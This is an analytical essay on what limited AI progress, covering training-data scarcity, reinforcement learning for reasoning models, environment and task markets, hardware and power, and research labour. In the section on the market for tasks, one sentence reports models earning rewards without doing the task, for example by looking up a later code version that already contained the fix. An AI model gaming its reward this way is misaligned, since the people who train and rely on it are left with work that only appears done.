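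Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many weights and estimated that strong weight decay could reduce the loss from 3.75 to 3.43, or the perplexity from about 43 to 31. They estimated that averaging infinitely many such models would reduce the loss to 3.17, a perplexity of 24, which standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Without extrapolation, an average of five 1.4-billion-weight models did as well as standard methods would with 3.75 times as much text. The estimated savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

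Several later experiments have the same general design. The savings in the table have different baselines, so they can't be ranked or multiplied together.

| Experiment | Human text (tokens) | Method | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million | Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09-fold |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million | Strong weight decay, five models averaged | 3.75-fold |
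| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 200 million | 32 rewritten versions of each document | 1.48-fold |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 200 million | Explanations inserted into each document | 1.80-fold |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 200–400 million | Hiding random words, on top of weight decay | about 1.3-fold |
| Yu and Xiong, 2026 | 0.8–4 billion | Rewriting aimed at what the model has not learned | 3.4- to 5.2-fold |

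Earlier researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, make much better use of repeated text than ordinary ones. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same with the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay for both, the ordinary model did better, at 3.42 against 3.48, so most of the reported advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model. Hiding words in an ordinary model's input still lowered its loss, but by at most about 0.03.

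They also found that Chinchilla's formula fits badly when compute varies but the amount of text is fixed. Because the formula has separate terms for model size and data, it predicts the same penalty for having less text at every size, but in the experiments the penalty was greater for larger models. Size and text therefore substitute for each other less well than the formula predicts. This casts doubt on Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, based on the formula, that after text runs out, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to those from up to a hundredfold increase in compute.

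All these methods save text by using more compute. Kim and colleagues' five averaged models took about 10²⁰ FLOP, if each made 16 passes through the text. One pass with a model of the Chinchilla size would have taken about 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the fourfold saving in text required roughly 10,000 times the compute. Developers can avoid some of the extra compute when the model is in use, since a single 300-million-weight model trained on the output of eight others kept 83% of their advantage. But a developer in 2025 that already needed all its chips for one pass could not have traded compute for text on a large scale. The largest models also used tens of thousands of times more text than these experiments. Although the experiments are strong evidence that small models waste much of their text, they give little indication of how much a leading developer could save.

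### Rewritten text and model collapse

Another way to stretch the supply is to have a language model rewrite human text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used Llama 3.1 to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopedia article up to 32 times. Mixing these versions with the originals lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, and adding more versions seemed unlikely to help much. It worked better to cut a document into pieces and insert explanations of how each piece leads to the next.

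Yu and Xiong trained three models on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla ratio calls for. Whenever a model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriting model with rewards for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and covering what the model being trained had not yet learned. The two larger models did better on a set of question-answering tests than models trained on the same amount of new human text, though Yu and Xiong caution that the results are not directly comparable. In both studies, the rewriting model had also learned from far more text than the model under test, and may have passed on some of that knowledge through the rewritten text. Tests in the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues suggest that this does not explain all of the gain.

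By 2026 synthetic text was a standard part of training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of producing it by generating over a trillion tokens. Models trained on web text rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or question-and-answer lists were better than models trained on carefully selected web text.

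Training on machine-written text also carries a risk called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that when each model in a series learns from the previous one's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Sampling explains part of the effect, because a finite sample can miss rare material, which therefore disappears first. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 10,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the expression is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences would probably never use the expression, and neither would its successors.

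But developers don't have to discard the human text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, several groups, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, found that mixing human and synthetic text reduces the problem. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested this with an especially unpromising source, a model's own output. A 300-million-weight model generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on human text alone. They tested only one generation, so the result doesn't rule out a slower decline over many generations. The evidence supports moderate confidence that collapse comes from replacing human text, not from adding to it.

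### Chips or text in 2025?

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues observed that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, which suggests that text was not yet the limiting input. They expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Developers could get about 70 trillion new words a year by hiring ten million people to type for eight hours every day, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold far more text than the open web, but using them would violate users' privacy, and the text is probably of lower quality.

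There is also direct evidence that chips were scarce. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, attributes the slower growth of pre-training runs to companies running out of GPUs and finding cheaper ways to improve their models. A researcher at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would occupy at least 200,000 of them. Growth then resumed as new hardware arrived. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that the largest models had about ten times as many weights in September 2026 as a year earlier. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, finds that more compute for initial training was still improving models, and describes a data bottleneck as something that could slow progress before 2030.

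The evidence that a general shortage of text limited the best models of 2025 is therefore weak. It consists of testimony and a high estimate of tokens per weight, and the chip shortage is a serious rival explanation. The claim could still be true, because a developer that had used up its best text might see disappointing results long before it ran out of usable text.

The evidence for shortages in particular fields is better. In another of their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model further on mathematical web pages. With standard settings, its average score on three mathematics tests was 30.6% after 4 billion tokens and 39.2% after all 73 billion, so the extra specialised text helped a model of that size. Eight models trained repeatedly on the 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.6%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving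 in data, though part of it came from better training settings that the 73-billion-token model lacked. In mathematics and programming, developers could also train models without more web text, by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

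## What limited reasoning models in 2024 and 2025?

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights and training method. Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces different outputs and training adjusts its weights to favour those that earn a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can assign the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code on test cases, so developers did not need people to mark each answer.

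### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in detail. The simpler of its two models, R1-Zero, started from a pre-trained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base and learned by reinforcement learning alone. Training repeated four operations:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second reward, for laying out the answer correctly, is left out here.
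3. The program compares each answer with the others in its group by computing its advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. It changes the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a right answer counts for more when it is rare. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

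Two parts of the formula keep a single batch from changing the model too much. One removes any gain from moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. The other subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 updates.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The reward did not depend on length, but long answers that included checks of earlier steps were right more often, so training made them more common. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, both length and accuracy jumped.

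### Results and cost

The table compares each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same company. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a programming contest.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
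| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (percentile among people) | 11 | 89 | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 88.5% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest on problems that take many steps to solve and whose solutions a computer can check. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that human judges did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some language tasks. R1-Zero provides a cleaner comparison because it is the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

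OpenAI published no compute figures for o1, only graphs in which its accuracy rises with the logarithm of the compute used for training and for answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o to a new method, not to much more training compute.

DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1, which also learned from rewritten examples and human preferences, brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This total excludes pre-training and earlier experiments. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. Pre-training used 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.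 If the chips performed as many operations per hour in both phases, reinforcement learning took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 40% of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o generated 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Extra compute helped GPT-4o much less, since it lacked the new training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

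### Why it had not happened earlier

The pre-trained model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem in 15.6% of attempts, which was R1-Zero's starting rate on AIME, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one right answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is 1.6%, and almost all the compute is wasted.

DeepSeek's first attempts fit this explanation. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. But size was not decisive, since DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for a conventionally fine-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications,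 lists two other models with 7 billion weights that reached 43.3% and 56.4% by reinforcement learning alone. The content of the pre-training probably matters as well as the number of weights.

The problems used to train reasoning models were available before 2024. DeepSeek used between 80,000 and 90,000 problems to train reasoning, and its mathematics problems came only from competitions held before 2023. Compute was also available, at least to any company that could afford to pre-train a model like DeepSeek's.

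The basic algorithm was also several years old. PPO, from 2017, does a similar job to the newer method but needs a second network to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual setting did considerably worse than the newer method, but after tuning it did almost as well. But DeepSeek did not know in advance which approach would work. It also tried grading every intermediate step and searching through possible continuations, as AlphaGo had searched through moves, and neither worked well at scale.

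Even after DeepSeek published its method, others struggled to use it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several models that research groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small version of R1. Most showed no meaningful improvement, and only one had large gains that held up across tests.

These comparisons support moderate confidence that the training recipe was the limiting input in 2024 for companies that already had a strong pre-trained model. R1-Zero's training raised its AIME score by 62 points using old problems and only $202,000 of chip time. The main rival explanation is that pre-trained models had only just become strong enough for the recipe to work. Applying the same recipe to models from 2020 to 2023 would show when it started to work.

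### New abilities or better use of old ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out ones the model already has. The researchers let each model try a problem up to k times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 tries. Training that raises its success rate per attempt from 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful but hardly changes what it can solve with enough tries.

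The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Training had made successful lines of reasoning more likely but had apparently eliminated some rarer ones. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's right answers to 25 very hard problems from another test, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

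Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, which again suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered little. But the study covers openly available models, most of them small and trained with modest compute. Khatri and colleagues cite the ProRL experiment, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond those of the original model. There is therefore moderate evidence that short training runs mainly bring out existing abilities, but weak evidence that this holds for runs as large as OpenAI's.

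DeepSeek and Yue et al. both found that small models gain more from distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, than from reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on 800,000 examples produced with R1. For a small developer, access to a better model's output helped more than a large reinforcement learning run.

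### How far compute could take it

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how results improve with reinforcement learning compute, C. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the share of new problems solved, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe B was about 2. Doubling the compute from C_mid then brings 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again brings 94%.

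Beyond that point, more compute is nearly useless unless something raises the ceiling. In one early test, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger pre-trained model also raised it. The larger model overtook one with 8 billion weights using only a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. However, removing individual components from the finished recipe hardly moved the ceiling and mainly changed the speed of learning.

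A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one large training run closely predicted the next 50,000. The run used about 53,000 mathematics problems, many of them more than once, so a shortage of problems did not stop progress on this kind of task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that such forecasts are reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that public data on the subject are thin.

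At first, developers had plenty of room to increase the compute used for reasoning training. This phase typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶ in total, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, tenfold increases every few months would bring reasoning training up to the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

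### The market for tasks

By 2025 developers wanted to train models for office work and software engineering as well as mathematics. Training on these tasks requires an environment, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code, and a grader that checks the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments, and reported these prices.

| Item | Typical price |
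|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a developer | often six or seven figures per quarter |

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that had started selling reinforcement learning environments. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. The article also reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, which at $20,000 each would have cost between $2 million and $20 million. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. By comparison, OpenAI's research and development compute cost roughly $9.5 billion in 2025.

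Tasks can be in short supply even if they account for a small share of spending, because compute is wasted without good ones. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that developers spend $2,400 of compute on each task. It assumes that they use each task five times and that each use costs $480, for 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from arguing that developers should pay more for them. It also attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16, which would lower the estimate to $600. By either estimate, a task can cost about as much as the compute used on it.

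Problems that money could not easily solve are better evidence of scarcity. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they could find experts, but had trouble supervising them and keeping quality high as production grew. Models sometimes earned the reward without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Tasks also had to be neither too hard nor too easy. Developers wanted success rates of at least 2% or 3%, and might discard a task once the rate reached about 70%, so they needed new tasks as models improved.

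Many of those interviewed sell environments and may overstate the shortage, but the prices and the developers' own complaints are also evidence of one. Together they support moderate confidence that a shortage of good tasks limited training for office work and complex software in 2025. There is little sign of a similar shortage in mathematics, where tasks are easy to make. Even for office work, the evidence that tasks were scarcer than compute is weak, and a shortage of tasks could not directly limit how many customers a company served.

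### Chips, memory and power

Chips limited both training models and running them for users, because companies can use the same chips for either. Packaging and memory still held back production of the newest chips in 2025, but older ones became cheaper to rent. In June 2025 Amazon cut prices for several kinds of GPU machine, including ones with H100 chips, by up to 45%. Many companies could therefore afford a training run the size of R1-Zero's, though a leading developer might still not get as many of the newest chips as it wanted.

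Reasoning increased the need for memory. While a Transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the keys and values for a 32,768-token answer take up about 11 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than an eighth of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Longer answers therefore reduce how many a chip can generate at once, which limits the number of users it can serve and slows reinforcement learning. Memory prices rose sharply in late 2025, after manufacturers had shifted capacity towards memory for AI. Reuters reported that Samsung charged $239 for a 32-gigabyte module of ordinary memory in November, up from $149 in September. The increase is good evidence of scarcity, but it came too late to explain much about the models of 2025.

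Electricity prices point to a shortage of power in some places. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid to be available. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next, partly because of data centres and partly because of plant closures and rule changes. For a 100-megawatt data centre, the higher price is about $10 million a year, very little compared with the cost of its chips. The wait for a grid connection and a finished building was a more serious problem. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. Idle chips are a strong sign that power or buildings were scarcer than chips, but this is one executive's account of one company.

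Microsoft rents computing power to customers, so its shortage is better evidence of a limit on serving models than on training them. R1 generated about 12 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o, which suggests that reasoning could quickly increase the computing power needed to serve models. There is moderate evidence that hardware and power limited serving in 2025, but only weak evidence that they limited the reasoning phase of training, at least early in the year, when that phase used only about a hundredth of the compute of the largest runs. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that developers had announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. They also listed energy among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

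## Were researchers themselves a limiting input?

By 2011 the ImageNet photographs were free to download, a suitable GPU cost about $500, and convolutional networks were two decades old. Yet no team entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest until 2012, according to Understanding AI, although eleven teams had competed in 2010. When the other inputs are available but unused, the missing one may be people able and willing to combine them. For the large AI companies of the 2020s, the question is whether more researchers would speed up progress without more chips for their experiments.

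### Who was willing to enter the contest

Geoffrey Hinton told Mitchell that Yann LeCun had realised a neural network could win the ImageNet contest and had tried to get the students and postdocs in his laboratory to enter, but "they all declined". In Toronto, Ilya Sutskever was sure that backpropagation would succeed on ImageNet and wanted Alex Krizhevsky to work on it. Either Hinton or Krizhevsky was reluctant, but the automatic transcript doesn't make clear which. Hinton bought two GPUs for Krizhevsky's bedroom, and Krizhevsky wrote what Hinton believes was much better code for convolutions than anyone else had written. Hinton recalls contributing a few ideas, including rectified units and dropout, and estimates that dropout helped by about one percentage point.

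Hinton is an interested party, and what he says about LeCun's laboratory is second-hand. He does credit a rival group with seeing the opportunity, which makes his story a little more believable. LeCun mentions no refusal when he describes 2012 in another interview with Mitchell, but his account suggests why students might have hesitated. In 2011 his group submitted a paper to CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of an image. LeCun says it matched or beat the best existing results and ran fifty times faster than its closest competitor. All three reviews were very negative, and one objection was that a network didn't need to learn features an engineer could design by hand. LeCun told the conference's organisers that he would advise his students not to bother submitting there again.

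In the late 1990s and early 2000s, students risked their careers by working on neural networks. One laboratory head, quoted in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, recalls having to pressure students to work on them because the students feared that reviewers would reject their papers.

LeCun agrees with Hinton about the code, and in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* he credits the Toronto group with "a very efficient implementation of ConvNets on GPUs". But this programming skill existed elsewhere. Cireşan and colleagues had fast GPU code by 2011 and had used it to set records on smaller image datasets, yet they did not enter a deep network in the contest either.

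After AlexNet won, others caught up quickly. Hinton recalls that Andrew Zisserman, until then a leading sceptic, had students or postdocs building better networks than Toronto's within about a year. They had a published design to copy, but their speed suggests that most groups had lacked a reason to try the method rather than the ability to learn it.

The evidence supports moderate confidence that willing and capable people were the limiting input for image recognition in 2011 and 2012. This conclusion is based more on what the teams did than on Hinton's recollections. The main rival explanation is that the method was not ready, since dropout was new in 2012 and AlexNet overfitted substantially without it. But if Hinton's estimate of dropout's benefit is right, a network without it would still have won easily. The delay was also short, at most three years from the release of ImageNet.

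Companies soon competed to hire researchers. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company solely to be bought, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for it. Hinton ended the auction at $44 million because the three preferred to work at Google, so the highest bidder might have paid more. The GPUs that trained AlexNet had cost about $1,000. Google may have paid partly for prestige or to keep the team away from competitors, but the gap between the two sums is still good evidence that experts had become scarce. In 2013 Facebook also agreed to let LeCun publish openly, stay in New York and keep his university post, the three conditions he had set for starting its research laboratory.

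### How shared software saved labour

In the 1980s a researcher who wanted to try a new kind of network had to write almost all the software from scratch. LeCun told Mitchell that he and a student spent about six months on a program for simulating neural networks, for which they also wrote their own version of the programming language Lisp. He was still finishing it after he moved to Toronto in mid-1987, and Hinton thought he was getting nothing done. Once the software existed, LeCun needed only two months at Bell Labs to beat all earlier results on a collection of handwritten postal codes.

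Shared software packages, called frameworks, later automated most of the work of deriving gradients and programming GPUs. Theano, Torch, Caffe, TensorFlow and PyTorch all offered some form of automatic differentiation. The researcher describes how the network turns an input into an output, and the framework computes the gradients by backpropagation, using a built-in rule for the slope of each operation. A researcher who adds a residual connection can change one line instead of working out new formulas and writing GPU code for them. Frameworks also made it easier to reuse other people's networks.

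Suppose that programming an idea takes three weeks and training the network takes one. A researcher who does one after the other can test 13 ideas a year. If a software framework cuts the programming to one working day, or a fifth of a week, the researcher can test 43, but needs 3.3 times as much compute. Better software can therefore make chips the limiting input instead of researchers' time.

There is little direct evidence of how much frameworks sped up research. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that frameworks greatly enhanced the benefits of GPUs and large datasets, but give no measurements. Bengio's group developed Theano and LeCun's laboratory at Facebook developed PyTorch, so neither is neutral. Frameworks spread during the same years as faster GPUs and the excitement over AlexNet, so their effect is hard to isolate. A good test would compare similar teams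 doing the same task with and without a framework. Without such a test, the evidence that a lack of software limited progress is weak, although frameworks almost certainly saved a great deal of work.

### Universities and companies

AlexNet's designers could train the world's best image network in a bedroom. By 2025 the largest training run, for Grok 4, used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet. A university laboratory with eight H800 chips, running all year at the speed estimated earlier for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, could perform about 8 × 10²² FLOP. This is a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and at that rate the laboratory would need about 6,000 years to train Grok 4.

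Most experiments were far smaller than this, but universities could not afford many of the important ones either. The reinforcement learning experiments of Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost over $800,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and occupy eight chips for nearly six years. The same eight chips could complete a training run the size of GPT-2's in less than five days. Academic researchers could still study small models, or test large ones that companies had released.

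These figures are strong evidence that by 2025 compute limited what a typical university could study. They don't show how much faster the whole field would have advanced if universities had had more chips. Companies could hire the researchers who needed chips, as Google had hired Hinton and his students, though this left universities with fewer experts to train the next generation.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

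Inside a company, compute and researchers can partly replace each other. A careful researcher can choose better experiments and so run fewer of them, but at some point an idea needs a test. Whitfill and Wu describe progress with the formula

growth of A = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K its research compute and L its research labour. F is the constant-elasticity formula introduced earlier, and σ is its elasticity of substitution. The parameter θ sets the overall pace, φ determines whether ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

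If companies minimise their costs, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r),

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, and training compute and GPU rental prices from Epoch AI. Wages came from company accounts where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The staff numbers include people who don't do research.

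Their estimate of 2.58 comes from this formula. For the estimate of −0.10, which counts experiments at the scale of the largest models, they divided K by training compute. One such experiment costs r times training compute. Arithmetic became cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive.

The same facts can support opposite answers. Suppose, for example, that wages stay the same, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, the largest training runs become 100 times bigger, and a company uses 40 times as much research compute per researcher.

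- Measured in compute, the price fell 10-fold and use per researcher rose 40-fold, so σ = ln 40/ln 10 = 1.6. Compute and researchers replace each other easily.
- Measured in full-scale experiments, the price rose 10-fold and the number per researcher fell to 0.4 of its old value, so σ = −ln 0.4/ln 10 = 0.4. Experiments and researchers are poor substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

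| Sample or method | σ, measured in compute | σ, measured in full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjustment based on local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line between easy and difficult substitution. The estimates in the right-hand column are more consistent, but they were made with research compute fixed at a third of training compute, so the number of full-scale experiments a company could run stays the same regardless of prices.

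The one-third figure comes from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of research and development compute that year, which implies that experiments and other research used about nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. The two figures may define training differently, since a training budget can include failed and exploratory runs. Replacing a constant ratio of a third with a constant ratio of nine would not affect either estimate of σ, because it only changes the constant in the formula. But both estimates would change if the ratio had risen from a third to nine over the decade, because research compute would then have grown 27 times more than Whitfill and Wu assumed.

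Which measure is better depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Kaplan and colleagues got the rule for model size wrong partly because most of their models were small, which suggests that researchers sometimes need large experiments. But Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a long training run from the first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could limit AI progress, but leaves this out of its model. Whether researchers or experiments were scarcer at the leading companies before 2025 remains unknown.

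### AI systems as research labour

AI models that can do research work offer another test, because they can increase a company's research labour much faster than hiring can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one company where this was happening. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings:

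- Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.
- AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

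Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If AI assistance caused most of the change, more research labour must have been valuable, and a shortage of it had probably slowed Anthropic in 2024 and 2025.

The increase in labour may have been much larger than the increase in speed. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much faster algorithms have to improve to double the overall rate of progress if compute keeps growing at its old rate. They have to improve three times as fast if algorithms and compute normally contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms normally contribute two thirds. Allowing for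 uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Cotra then assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. With the same compute, improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The answer depends heavily on labour's exponent. With the exponent of 0.8 from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, the same two- to threefold improvement requires 2.4 to 3.9 times as much labour.

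METR's estimate also bears on σ. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research output if experimental compute stayed fixed, so algorithms could not improve 2.5 or three times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the acceleration rules out strong versions of the compute bottleneck, but not one that appears later. However, Anthropic may also have increased its experimental compute faster than before, in which case labour would explain less of the acceleration and this reasoning would be weaker.

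AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute that runs them as a separate input from the compute used for experiments. They note that human labour could remain a bottleneck if AI can do only some of the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

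Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to compare the shortage of labour with the shortage of experimental compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

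The public evidence supports moderate confidence that research labour was one of the limits on Anthropic's progress before AI began to supply more of that labour. There is only weak evidence that labour limited progress more than compute for experiments did.

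## How confidently can anyone say which input was binding?

The evidence that any single input was the limit throughout is weak, even where the evidence about a particular field and year is strong. Some researchers have proposed datasets, computing power or the fit between ideas and chips as the limit for the whole history of deep learning, or even of AI. Famous successes support each account, but each also conflicts with some of the controlled comparisons.

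### Datasets

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross took six well-known advances in AI and asked how long the key algorithm and the key dataset had existed before each one.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
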